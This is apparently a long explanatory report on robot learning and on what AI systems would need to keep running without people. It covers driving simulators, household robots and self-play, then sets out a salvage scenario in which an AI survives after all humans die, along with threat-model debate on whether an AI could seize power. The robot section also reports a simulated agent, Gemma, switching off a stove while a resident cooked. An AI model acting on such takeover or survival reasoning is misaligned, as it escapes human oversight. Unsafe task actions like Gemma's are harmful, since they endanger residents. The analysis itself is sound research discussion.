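The results for Gigaflow, the Tartu policies and Gigapixel all come from simulators or recorded scenes, not from a self-trained policy driving a real car on a public road. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues acknowledge that engineers must apply techniques for moving policies from simulation to reality before anyone can make claims about the physical world.

A short drive through a city would show that the sensors, the policy and the car work together, but it would reveal very little about how often the car would crash. If humans have one police-reported crash per 829,000 km, engineers would need about 2.5 million km without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that a self-trained car does no worse. One car travelling day and night at 40 km/h would take seven years to cover that distance. Gigaflow simulates it in about 20 minutes at its training speed. This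 is why researchers would like to rely on simulated results, and why errors in the simulated traffic matter so much.

Real roads also contain things that these simulators leave out. Gigapixel has no debris, unusual obstacles, bad weather or changes in lighting. Its teacher also has information that the student's cameras can't provide, such as the position of a car hidden behind a lorry, so the student can't work out the teacher's answer in those scenes.

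Sisask and colleagues think their policies collide and leave the road too often for real traffic. The policies also trained with perfect information about every nearby vehicle, which a real car lacks when a wall blocks its view or its sensors make a mistake. The researchers plan to add blocked views and sensor errors to the simulator. The perception software on their car doesn't distinguish pedestrians from vehicles, so the policy will have to tell them apart by size and speed.

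## How do robots learn household and factory work, and does self-play help?

A robot that folds laundry or fits parts together constantly handles objects, unlike a driver, who tries not to touch anything. Companies and laboratories mostly train such robots on recordings of people, then let them practise without an opponent. Self-play is hard to apply to work such as folding laundry.

### A shirt is not an opponent

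Folding a shirt involves no opponent that exploits the robot's mistakes and gets better as the robot does, so somebody has to decide what the robot should practise next.

A designer could invent a contest for a task such as folding a shirt. In Plappert and colleagues' table-top game, one simulated arm, Alice, arranged objects and another, Bob, had to reproduce the arrangement. If they played with a shirt, Alice would probably learn to leave it in a crumpled heap, since a heap is much harder to copy exactly than a neat square, and Bob would get little practice at folding. The designer could reward Alice only for neat arrangements, but would then have to define neatness.

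Defining a well-folded shirt is a problem whether or not robots compete at folding. A program can measure how straight the edges are, but the owner may care more about creases, or about whether the shirt fits on the shelf. Factory work is often easier to score, because a pin is either in its hole or not, but like shirt folding, it usually has no opponent.

Cloth is also hard to simulate. Six numbers can describe a rigid block's position and orientation. A simulator that represents a towel as a grid of 50 by 50 points needs three numbers for each point, or 7,500 in all, and must calculate how every part of the towel bends, stretches and rubs against the rest. Small errors matter, since even a slightly misplaced corner can affect the quality of the final fold, according to a laundry-robot company that works with Physical Intelligence, a developer of general AI models for robots. Garments also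 vary so much in size, fabric and shape that an accurate simulation of one T-shirt would not be enough.

Real laundry is well suited to practice because a robot can crumple a shirt again by itself, and a bad fold rarely damages anything. This may partly explain why companies report better results for folding than for most other chores.

### From human video to trial and error

A robot foundation model is a large model that engineers train on varied robot, video and text data and then adapt to many tasks. These models have become the default for robots that handle objects, according to the research institute Epoch AI.

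Training usually begins with data from people. In *Project Go-Big*, the Californian humanoid robot company Figure is collecting human video on a very large scale with a partner that owns more than 100,000 homes. Figure says its robots learned to navigate cluttered real places from first-person human video alone.

Video shows what people did with their hands, but not which motor commands would make a robot do the same. Demonstrations supply that information. Often a person controls the robot remotely while a computer records the camera images and the commands. The start-up Sunday Robotics instead has people do chores in gloves whose shape and sensors match its robot's hands. The gloves cost about $200 to make, according to News Anyway's *Sunday Robotics Home Robot Folds Clothes in Unfamiliar Houses with 99.1% Success* (2026).

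Imitation learning then trains the policy to copy these recordings. In its simplest form, training minimises

E[‖π(o) − a‖²]

where o is what the cameras and sensors recorded, a is the movement the person made, π(o) is the movement the policy would make, and E is the average over all the recordings.

A robot that has only copied good examples also needs practice in recovering from its own mistakes, as the Gigapixel driving students did. The driving students had an automatic teacher, but a laundry robot usually needs a human one. When the robot goes wrong, a person shows it the right movement from there, and engineers add the correction to the training data.

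Reinforcement learning comes last. It rewards the robot for finishing the task, so the policy can drop hesitations and clumsy movements it copied from people. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence introduced π\*0.6, a version of its model trained this way to work faster and succeed more often on real tasks. Simulated practice is especially useful for balance and movement. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a control layer trained entirely in simulation, in more than 200,000 environments at once, with extensive domain randomisation.

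Combining so many kinds of data causes problems. If half the demonstrators fold a shirt's sleeves in first and the other half start by folding the shirt in two, a model that averages the two methods will do neither properly. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a model that avoids this by learning from labels as well as movements. The labels describe the steps, speed and quality of each recording, and pictures sometimes show how the scene should look at the end of a step. The model can then learn from poor attempts without copying them later, because its instructions can specify fast, high-quality work.

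The training data for π0.7 also included attempts by specialist robots that had practised with reinforcement learning. The company reports that the general model matched these specialists at folding laundry, making espresso and building boxes. It could also fold T-shirts with two heavy industrial arms, although the company had recorded no folding with those arms. Its success rate equalled that of expert human operators who had an average of 375 hours' experience controlling robots remotely but were trying the task on those arms for the first time.

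π0.7 had more trouble with a new kitchen appliance. When the company asked it to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, it made a few false starts and completed only part of the task. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. After several such sessions, engineers trained a second policy to produce the step-by-step instructions, and the robot could then use the air fryer without a human coach. A search of the training data found two recordings of robots closing air fryers, so π0.7 had some prior exposure to the appliance.

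### Working in unfamiliar homes

Epoch AI warns that most demonstrations show robots that engineers have adapted to one task in one setting, so their skills may not transfer. In September 2026 Figure published a test of such transfer, in which its humanoids tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 San Francisco-area homes where they had never worked before.

Figure's robots completed 56% of the trials, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. A control model with the same task-specific training, but without Figure's large dataset of human behaviour, completed 9%. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026), reports 237 successes in 420 trials and says that the evaluation was blind.

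If the trials were independent, the 95% interval for the success rate would be 52% to 61%. The real interval is a little wider because trials in the same home, 14 on average, share its layout and furniture. But the gap between 56% and 9% is far too large to be due to chance, so the human data almost certainly helped. The robots had not encountered the homes or objects before, but they had practised the three tasks elsewhere. These are company figures without independent peer review, according to Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes*.

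Sunday Robotics reports the highest success rate, but for a single task. It says that its wheeled robot, Memo, folded garments from baby clothes to 8XL shirts with 99.1% success in homes it had never entered before. News Anyway reports that Memo learned first from the glove recordings and then from its own mistakes, with a fleet of robots practising at the company. Sunday is also teaching it to vacuum, fasten zips and make coffee, but does not yet consider any of those skills reliable.

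These two results suggest that robots can now do a few household tasks in places they have never seen, and that extra training on a single task can make a robot very reliable at it. Neither result shows that a robot can do whatever a household needs. In RoboColosseum's more varied tests, no policy was reliable.

The evidence from workplaces is weaker. A robot using a Physical Intelligence model worked without help 92% of the time at a commercial laundry, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). At a BMW factory in 2025, an earlier Figure robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts into position for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about one every 50 seconds. BMW installed extra barriers and improved the factory's wireless network for the pilot, according to Market Business News. Because the robot did one job in a place prepared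 for it, its record is little evidence of how it would perform in unfamiliar workplaces.

Simulated homes let researchers measure how much a change of house affects a robot's performance. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested an AI model called Gemma, which controlled a simulated robot and the smart devices around it, on 174 combinations of a task and a new home. Gemma's success rate fell from 60.3% on the same tasks in the main house to 42.0% in the new homes, although a scripted program could complete all of these tasks in all of these homes. Gemma also broke the rules in 15 of the new trials, which it had never done in the main house. For example, in seven of eight homes it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking.

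More varied training helps, but with diminishing returns. *RoboCasa365* (2026) tests robot policies in ten simulated kitchens that they did not train in. Policies trained on demonstrations from five kitchens succeeded in 29.6% of trials. The success rate rose to 39.6% with 25 kitchens, but only to 44.7% with 2,500. Other limits, such as the robot's basic skill at grasping, probably mattered more by then.

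### Practice without an opponent

According to *RoboBridge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot usually involves adjusting the simulator, collecting new demonstrations in the real setting and training further. Two recent experiments skipped the real-world demonstrations and further training, and neither used self-play.

Tang and colleagues started with a general model that could already reason about text and images. In each round of a task, the model looks at camera images, writes out its reasoning and names the next position for the robot's hand. Ordinary control software then moves the arm. The researchers gave it no demonstrations. It attempted each simulated task several times from the same starting point, with a reward R of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training made the choices in an attempt more or less likely according to

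advantage = (R − average R) / standard deviation of R

where the average and the standard deviation cover the whole group of attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure one of −0.58. If all eight fail, every attempt scores the same and the model learns nothing.

A matched opponent would have been useful here, because a player that wins half its games against a copy of itself will almost always have both wins and losses in a group of eight. Tang and colleagues' model began with a success rate of about 2% on its first training tasks, and at that rate 85% of groups of eight attempts would contain only failures. On a set of longer tasks, it began at 0.4%. The researchers therefore trained it on the easier tasks first. By the time they added the longer ones, its success rate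 on them had risen to 39.0% without any practice on them.

The skills also carried over to simulators that the model had not trained in. After practicing one-armed tasks in LIBERO, it picked up objects with an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a second simulator in 39.9% of trials, up from 10.7% before training. After further practice in the second simulator, it succeeded in 37.3% of the varied tasks in a third, up from 5.4%. A version of π0.5 that had learned from real robot data succeeded in 28.0%. On the real robot, the final model succeeded in 18 of 30 trials, and the version that had practiced only in LIBERO succeeded in seven.

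In the real-world trials, the robot only had to lift an object by 10 cm or push three blocks into line. Even on very fast hardware, the model needs about 4.3 seconds of reasoning before each move. Successful trials took 7 to 24 rounds, so the reasoning alone would take from half a minute to almost two minutes. A setting that cut the reasoning to about a quarter lowered the model's success rate on LIBERO from 74.4% to 21.9%. Harder jobs, such as choosing a chemical to test whether a liquid was alkaline, also required a detailed description of the robot in the prompt.

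Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-HLM*, trained a humanoid without real robot data in a different way. They photographed a real place with a smartphone, and an AI agent used the pictures to build a simulated copy, including the weight and friction of objects and the way cabinet doors open. People then controlled a simulated humanoid to record 15 demonstrations of each of three long tasks. A program turned these 45 recordings into 4,800 by moving the objects and adapting the robot's movements to match:

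new hand position = T(new) · T(old)⁻¹ · old hand position

Each T describes where an object is and which way it faces. If the hand originally approached a box from 10 cm to its left, it still does so after the program moves and turns the box.

The program tried every new movement in the simulator and kept only the successful ones. If the simulated robot stopped 3 cm short of a table, the program could move the table 3 cm and try again. This is sensible because any arrangement in which the robot succeeds is a valid example to learn from.

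A policy trained by imitation on these recordings completed 66.7% of full tasks on a real humanoid, 20 percentage points more than the same kind of policy trained on real demonstrations under matched conditions. In five further tests with changed conditions, success rose from 23% to 69% without any new real demonstrations. These results are strong evidence that simulated data can replace real robot data, at least in a place that researchers have scanned. The method still depended on people, because each of the 4,800 recordings derives from a human demonstration.

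Someone still has to run experiments like these, judge the results and change the training. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave much of this work to coding agents, AI programs that write and run software. The agents first built a practice station with human feedback. They wrote safety limits, a routine that puts the objects back after each attempt, and a success detector based on a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. They then worked alone, reading research papers, changing the training code, running it on real robots and studying the failures.

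Xiao and colleagues tested three agents, built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot, on a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a marked position. All three agents solved it in simulation, two of them within about two hours, but two of the three failed on real hardware. The researchers attribute the failures to friction, the robots' own dynamics and block movements that varied between trials. Each agent could practise on the real robot and revise its approach instead of reusing a finished policy from the simulator, so these were failures to transfer a method, which is usually easier than transferring a policy.

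For later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine hand-written rules with learned policies, and the results improved. The agents reached success rates of up to 99% on tasks such as putting pins into 4 mm holes and cutting a cable tie. These rates allow eight retries, so 99% does not mean that the robot nearly always succeeded at the first attempt. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% within eight tries. They were not independent, since the robot could respond to its last mistake, and this ability to recover is useful in itself.

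Using eight robots instead of one cut the pushing task from about five hours to two, but increased the total robot time from about five hours to 16. The cost of running the AI models grew even faster than the number of robots. The Decoder's *Nvidia research shows robots that train themselves through AI coding agents* points out that the agents spent much of their time reading logs, writing code and waiting while the robots stood idle.

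### Can machines do without human data?

AlphaGo Zero led to an argument about human knowledge that now extends to robots. In 2017 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about what the program proved. They had debated for years whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky, in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, stressed that a fairly simple program had surpassed centuries of accumulated human knowledge of Go in three days, without using any of it. If other abilities are like Go, accumulated human knowledge gives little protection against being overtaken quickly. Hanson replied in *What Evidence in AlphaGo Zero?* that computer scientists had long been able to build simple tools that beat people at particular tasks. He argued that matching people across the whole economy would take a great many tools, and that one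 more success at one task is weak evidence that a single system could soon replace all those tools.

Yudkowsky's argument depends on Go being typical, and household work is so far not much like Go. Go programs could discard human games because they had exact rules and a clear winner. Figure's robots had neither, and adding human data raised their success rate about sixfold, which supports Hanson's caution about generalising from Go. But Hanson's assumption that breadth requires many separate tools looks weaker than it did. π0.7 folds laundry, makes coffee and builds boxes with one network, and Tang and colleagues' model learned to control robots without measurable loss on nine tests of reasoning, programming and vision. Both models got much of their breadth from human data, which one would not have expected from either man's account of AlphaGo Zero.

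In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus questioned whether AlphaGo Zero had begun without knowledge. He pointed out that it had not learned its tree search or the layout of its network from data. He concluded that other problems would require machines to have other built-in structures, such as ways of representing objects, places and causes.

Marcus describes AlphaGo Zero correctly, but it is less clear whether engineers have to build such structures into robots. In a simulated kitchen, the ENPIRE agents improved a foundation model by adding conventional planning and object-detection tools, which moved the hand above an object before the model tried to grasp it. That fits Marcus's view, but Tang and colleagues' model used no planner or object detector and still improved from 1.6% to 74.4% on LIBERO. Its designers hadn't built in its extensive knowledge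 of objects, which it had learned from other data before it was trained on robots. Marcus seems right that useful learning rarely starts from a blank slate, but he leaves out the possibility that earlier learning can supply most of the knowledge a robot needs to start with.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, accept that human data is a good starting point but argue that it will not be enough. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say that good human data is running out in important fields and cannot contain discoveries that people have not made. They argue that an agent's own experience has neither limit, because it grows and improves with the agent. They expect rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, with people choosing which effects matter.

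ENPIRE offers some support for that last point, since its agents turned camera images and force estimates into a usable test of success. But people still had to show the agents what success looked like, and success with pins and cable ties is much easier to judge than whether a living room is tidy. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that the self-play systems of the 2010s did not progress from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones.

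Skild AI bases its case for physical self-play on a stronger claim, that models trained on human data "are capped at human capability". Go provides some support, since a program trained through self-play soon overtook one trained on human moves. But the claim is too sweeping as a general rule, because a model can combine the best parts of many people's work. Even a robot with ordinary human skill could get more done than people by working all night.

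Any limit that human data places on performance matters only to robots close to reaching it. People can make a bed nearly every time, while Figure's robots completed little more than half of their household trials. Robots are also typically three to ten times slower than people, according to Epoch AI. In most household work, human data is therefore still improving performance, and there is little evidence yet that it is holding robots back. Human data may already limit some skills that robots learn by remote control, because people are much clumsier steering a heavy arm from a distance than using their own hands. Reinforcement learning can improve on such demonstrations without an opponent, as π\*0.6 was meant to do.

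In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Kyle Vedder expects robots to follow the path of language models. Imitation gave language models broad abilities, he argues, but also made them confidently wrong, because a model that only watches never learns what its own actions cause. Reinforcement learning corrected much of this by rewarding the final result. He says robot models now have similar reliability problems, and people can't keep correcting them by hand for every new task. He proposes copying real places into a conventional physics simulator, letting robots practise there by reinforcement learning, and then returning them to the real world.

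Different experiments support different parts of this plan. Yang and colleagues copied a real place into a simulator and used it to train a working policy, but by imitation. Tang and colleagues used reinforcement learning, but in existing simulators instead of copies of real places. Sunday's robots and the ENPIRE agents improved by practicing on real hardware, so the simulator may be less necessary than Vedder expects, at least for tasks that are easy to repeat.

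His comparison with language models is also weak because reinforcement learning worked best for them in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A robot that practised in a copy of a kitchen would also need a reward that covered everything the household cares about. If the reward did not penalise mistakes like Gemma's habit of switching off the stove while someone was cooking, more practice would not correct them.

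Vedder and Skild agree that robots should learn from people first and then practise in a simulator, but they differ over whether the practice needs an opponent. Skild says that researchers lost interest in self-play because it was simpler to reward results that a computer can verify, and that reason applies to most chores. An opponent might still help by making tasks harder at the right pace, which Tang and colleagues had to do by hand. To test this, researchers would have to train the same robot model in the same simulator for the same time, once with an opponent and once with ordinary rewards, and then try both versions in unfamiliar homes. The closest comparison so far comes from driving, where the Gigapixel student gained much more from practising on its own mistakes than from practising with copies of itself.

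## What would an AI have to do to keep itself running without people?

Robots that fold laundry or fit pins into holes still depend on people for their electricity, spare motors and chips. To keep running without people, AI systems would have to do the work of everyone who supplies these things and everyone who supplies those suppliers.

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI" that January because she thinks people use "artificial general intelligence" too loosely to forecast it. A self-sufficient AI population consists of AI systems and the chips, factories, power plants and robots that sustain them. It qualifies if, after every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", by which she means until they reach hard physical limits.

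The definition depends on what has been built as well as what an AI could do. An AI that could run a power station through robots would not be self-sufficient while people still did the physical maintenance. Cotra is comfortable with this because she expects companies to automate the work soon after AI becomes able to do it. She is interested in whether AI systems could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also shut itself down, but she thinks an AI could plausibly seize power while still relying on people for physical work.

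### Surviving, replacing and growing

Keeping AI running can mean three increasingly difficult things. Survival means running existing equipment with the parts already available. Replacement means making new equipment as fast as the old wears out. Growth means making equipment faster than it wears out.

Suppose an AI population runs on 10,000 chips that last six years each. It could survive for a while without making chips if it had robots that could install spares. It would have to make about 1,670 chips a year to stay the same size indefinitely, and another 1,000 to grow by 10% in the first year.

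Engineers sometimes count replacement as repair. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who worked on designs for self-replicating factories, define repair as anything a machine does to itself that leaves its number, mass and complexity unchanged, including swapping a part. For an AI without people, the source of the new part matters a great deal, because a robot can fit a spare chip in a few minutes even if nobody can make another.

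Cotra points out that AI systems could at first grow in number by making their own software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. To keep growing after those gains ran out, they would need more chips, buildings and power. Over longer periods they would have to find new sources of energy and raw materials, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

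### Living on salvage

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has argued that survival might be fairly easy for an AI as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann. In his example, everyone dies at once, leaving one such AI on a chip connected to a solar panel, with two robots that it controls remotely. The robots collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, and every chip they connect runs another copy of the AI. They also build more robots from scavenged parts and repair one another. Byrnes says that solar panels can last 30 years and graphics chips for decades, particularly if the AI keeps them cool and free of dust. He thinks robots could find hundreds of millions more chips in large data centres.

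The electricity grid would probably fail within days or weeks without people, so the example starts with a solar panel. Many household panels switch off when the grid does, but Byrnes expects a good engineer could keep them running with car batteries and some wiring.

The robots are a weaker point. One accident could disable both of them, and if each robot made from car parts is clumsier than its builder, the fleet gets worse as it grows. As evidence that crude robots are good enough, Byrnes cites remote-controlled ones that students built for about $20,000, which can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal. But building a robot is much harder than cooking a meal. An AI that started with a thousand factory-made robots would be much more likely to keep itself running.

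The example also works only if the AI fits on a single chip. If a data-centre chip draws 700 watts, and a 400-watt solar panel averages 15% of its rated output because of nights and clouds, each chip needs about 12 panels. A model that needs eight chips would need more than 90 panels, plus batteries.

Salvage is much better for survival than for growth. An AI that started with one chip and doubled the number in use every month would use up a stock of a hundred million in 27 months. Byrnes accepts that running a chip industry would take the AI a long time, but he thinks it would have the time and could choose simpler methods. It could draw circuits with electron beams, which he considers far easier than using the extreme-ultraviolet light that makes today's advanced chips. Electron beams are so slow that a company would need square kilometres of machines, but an AI without competitors might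 accept slow production.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself. People run the grid that powers data centres, and it has many parts that break. Graphics chips last about five to seven years, and only a few companies can do each step in making new ones. Much of what those companies know is "local and illegible", meaning engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship. Other organisations have struggled to copy it.

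An AI might be able to work all this out, but AI Impacts argues that the AI could be confident of its skills only after testing them, and that people would notice an AI practising chip manufacture more easily than one lying about its goals.

Byrnes and AI Impacts disagree less than they seem to. A small population living on salvage could survive even if it could not keep today's data centres running. They also give different figures for how long a chip lasts, but the difference matters little to a small population. With 10,000 chips in use and a hundred million in store, even six years per chip would make the supply last 60,000 years on paper, so the stored chips would decay long before the AI had used them all. The difference matters much more to an AI that needs most of the world's chips at once, because it would have only a few years to learn to make more.

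### From a chip back to a mine

Suppose a bearing wears out in a pump that cools a data centre. The water slows, and the chips heat up and eventually shut down. The temperature readings don't reveal the cause, since a blocked filter, a leak or a faulty sensor could produce the same readings. A robot has to go and look, which may mean climbing a ladder or squeezing behind a pipe. It then has to shut the right valves, undo bolts that may have rusted, and press in a new bearing without tilting it. If the gasket tears, the robot has to cut another from whatever material it can find.

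If that was the last bearing in the store, the AI has to make more. This takes hardened steel, very accurate gauges and grinding machines, which contain bearings too.

| Link in the chain | Work that has to continue | Abilities it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Finding and replacing failed boards and cables | Fault diagnosis, dexterity |
| Power | Running power stations, clearing fallen trees from lines, replacing transformers | Fault diagnosis, mobility, long-term planning |
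| Cooling | Cleaning filters, finding leaks, changing pumps | Fault diagnosis, touch, dexterity |
| Repair | Mending all the other machines, including the robots | Fault diagnosis, touch, dexterity, improvisation |
| Spare parts | Predicting what will fail, then making, checking and storing parts | Long-term planning, touch, dexterity |
| Chip factories | Keeping hundreds of production steps correctly adjusted | Fault diagnosis, improvisation, long-term planning |
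| Transport | Loading, driving and unloading, and maintaining roads and ports | Mobility, dexterity, improvisation |
| Mining | Finding ore, digging it out and clearing blockages | Mobility, improvisation, long-term planning |

The chain also branches. A mine needs explosives and tyres, a chip factory needs very pure chemicals, and each of these inputs has its own suppliers.

*The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (Yamakawa, 2024) lists 21 technologies an AI would need to run without people, including self-diagnosis, spare parts, energy supply and a sense of touch. Yamakawa compiled the list partly by asking ChatGPT and had language models rate each item's difficulty, so the ratings are weak evidence. The list has no separate entries for dexterity or mobility, although much of the repair and mining it covers depends on them.

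Many of these jobs are also far apart. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee debate how many people an AI-run economy would still need if robots did most of the physical work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives examples of such jobs, including replacing cables on telephone poles and working in crawl spaces. He says that even if a robot can do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the rest. Cotra thinks a few thousand people might be enough alongside millions of robots, while Lee expects far more would be needed, possibly tens of millions.

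Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, asked how anyone could automate the many small industries behind chips and power, where automation would be less profitable. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over most of this work, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. If she is right, the number of jobs matters less than whether one robot can learn most of them.

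### Making every part, including the last few percent

Von Neumann studied what a machine would need to build a copy of itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA study from the summer of 1980, describes his best-known design. The machine operates in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether it is the one needed, and throws it back if not. Once it has found and joined all the parts, it copies its tape into the new machine and switches it on.

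The main weakness of this design is that the machine doesn't have to make its own parts. If the parts are complete enough, reproduction becomes trivial. For example, a robot that only had to put a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot would count as reproducing itself.

NASA's team therefore asked what it would take to start from raw materials. They designed a 100-ton "seed" factory for the Moon that would dig up lunar soil and turn it into another 100 tons of its own machinery every year. Such a factory needs closure, which means that it can supply all of its own parts, materials and energy. The team distinguished three requirements:

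- Matter closure: the factory can make and assemble everything it consists of.
- Energy closure: it can generate enough power, in a usable form.
- Information closure: it can control every process without outside help.

They also drew up eleven practical questions, such as whether the factory can mine, transport, inspect, store and repair everything in it. For each question, designers have to ask whether the factory can do the job at all, whether it can do enough of it, and whether it can do it fast enough.

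Closure is hard to achieve because every machine added to fill a gap has parts of its own. Freitas and Zachary explain when this process ends. Suppose a factory starts with n kinds of parts, and making each one requires machines that add m new kinds on average. If m stays the same at every step, the total is

n + nm + nm² + … = n / (1 − m), provided that m is less than 1.

With 1,000 kinds of parts and an m of 0.5, the list ends at 2,000. With an m of 0.9, it ends at 10,000, and if m is 1 or more, it never ends. The world economy shows that a complete set of machines is possible, at least with people to run them, but Freitas and Zachary did not know how small such a set could be. *Are self replicating machines feasible* defines full closure as making every component and every tool needed to make those components.

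Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could make 90–96% of what it needs, a share known as its closure. The rest are known as "vitamin parts", because a factory needs only small amounts but can't do without them. Freitas and Gilbreath give microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments as examples.

A percentage of mass can make a factory seem much closer to independence than it is. The NASA team measured how much soil a lunar factory would have to process to obtain enough of each element:

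R = O / (E × I)

R is the number of kilograms of soil needed per kilogram of product, O is the element's share of the product, I is its share of the soil, and E is the fraction the factory extracts, which the team set at 0.93. Aluminium makes up 6.8% of the soil in the lunar plains, so a product that is 20% aluminium needs about 3 kg of soil per kilogram. Copper makes up only 14.4 parts per million, so a product that is 1% copper needs about 750 kg.

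If the factory processes 10 kg of soil per kilogram of product, it gets all the aluminium it needs but little more than 1% of the copper. Even if it can supply everything else, and so 99% of its own mass, it can't wind most of its motors.

The team's estimates for whole factories show the same pattern. For each of three lists of materials, 2 to 14 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of product was enough for over 90% closure. Full closure took 45 kg for the simplest list, which had 18 elements, and 2,984 kg for the longest, which had 84. Many ores on Earth are far richer than lunar soil. The estimates also cover only raw materials, so a factory with plenty of silicon may still be unable to make chips.

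For a lunar factory, the NASA team suggested that importing the last 5–10% from Earth might be cheaper. An AI without people would have no supplier, only the stocks people had left, such as Byrnes's salvaged chips. A factory that needs one ton of vitamin parts a year and has 30 tons in store can run for 30 years at its present size. If it doubles in size every year, it needs 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 16 tons, and runs out in the fifth year.

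Chips may well be the last of the vitamin parts (those that have to be imported) to be made locally. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a plan for lunar industry that develops over six generations of manufacturing and makes all its electronics locally only in the sixth.

### How much work repairs would take

A fleet of robots has to repair itself as well as everything else. If each repair takes H robot-hours and each robot works for F hours between failures, the share of the fleet's labour that goes into repairing robots is H/F.

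If a repair takes 10 robot-hours and each robot fails once every 168 working hours (a week of nonstop work), repairs take up 10/168, or about 6%, of the fleet's labour. If each robot fails every 24 hours, repairs take up about 42%. At one failure every 10 hours, they would take up all of it.

Broken robots also stand idle. If each failure puts a robot out of action for ten hours, a robot that fails weekly spends about 89% of its time on other useful work, and one that fails every 24 hours spends about 41%.

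Making the replacement parts takes labour too. If mining, transport and manufacturing add another 10 robot-hours to each repair, the share of the fleet's labour spent on repairs rises to 12% if each robot fails weekly and 83% if each fails every 24 hours. In the second case, the robots would have only 17% of their time left to keep the power stations and chip factories running. Reliability therefore matters more in a self-sufficient system than in an ordinary factory, where someone else makes the parts.

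Lee considers durability and hands the two main obstacles for humanoid robots. His example of the durability problem is a robot that has to go back to the factory every week because a motor in its elbow wears out. A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. He suspects that some human abilities may depend on living tissue and be very hard to reproduce in steel and plastic.

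By this arithmetic, weekly failures look less serious than Lee suggests, but only if another robot can fix the elbow on the spot in about ten hours. If the repair needed a specialised factory and took 100 robot-hours in total, weekly failures would use up 60% of the fleet's labour. Lee says that an AI could tolerate robots that break every week if it needed only a thousand of them, but he is concerned about the much larger number that a whole economy would need.

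Cotra responds mainly by asking whether it would be right to extrapolate the trend if everybody agreed that a robot's body was good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee agrees that manufacturing costs tend to fall predictably, but says that reliability doesn't improve as predictably. Cotra also suggests that a very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop small self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. Such machines might repair themselves as tissue does, but nobody has built one, so they are weak evidence that durability won't be a problem.

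### Hands that can feel

Much of the repair work depends on touch. A mechanic can feel a bolt start to cross-thread before any damage is visible, and can often work by feel where the hand blocks the view. The gripping surfaces of one human hand contain about 17,000 touch receptors, according to The Robot Report.

Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that today's robots have neither the hands nor the right training data for such work. Most industrial robots still use two parallel fingers or a suction cup. He says nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lasting enough for industrial use.

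In his argument about data, Brooks contrasts touch with speech recognition, an earlier success of machine learning. Systems that turn speech into text learned from sound that engineers had first processed to preserve what a human listener needs, using methods originally developed for telephone networks. Brooks says that touch has no comparable foundation, and that companies training humanoids on video record what hands do but not the forces they apply. A person tightening a bolt correctly can look the same on video as one about to strip its thread.

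The sensors are improving. Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?* describes a robot hand with more than 1,000 touch sensors in each fingertip, although its maker concedes that general dexterity is still a problem. Brooks's argument about data would still apply to this hand, because somebody would have to collect the recordings or let the robot practise.

Cotra thinks robots are held back more by their "brains" than by their bodies, and that the same was true of self-driving cars. She isn't sure whether engineers don't know how to make a great robot hand or just can't make one profitably. No laundry would buy a hand that cost $100 million, but an AI might still find a few worth making for its most delicate work. Collier mentions that robots might also make up for a poor sense of touch with other sensors, as many self-driving cars supplement their cameras with lidar.

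Results from real robots partly support Cotra. The ENPIRE robots, for example, don't have human-like hands but learned to fit pins precisely into holes. But their workstation was prepared for the task, and a failed attempt did no harm, whereas a robot that strips the thread on the only spare pump can't try again.

Equipment could also become easier for robots to handle. Lee says that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned equipment for them, for instance with bigger knobs. An AI that built its own data centres could design every pump to slide out as a single module. This would help with replacement and growth more than with survival, because at first the AI would have to maintain equipment designed for human hands.

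### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this isn't in any textbook. In the NASA team's terms, the factories would have the machinery for matter closure but lack information closure.

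Nobody has run this experiment, so "decades" is a guess. Companies' difficulty in copying one another's methods is better evidence, but it doesn't show how long a determined effort would take.

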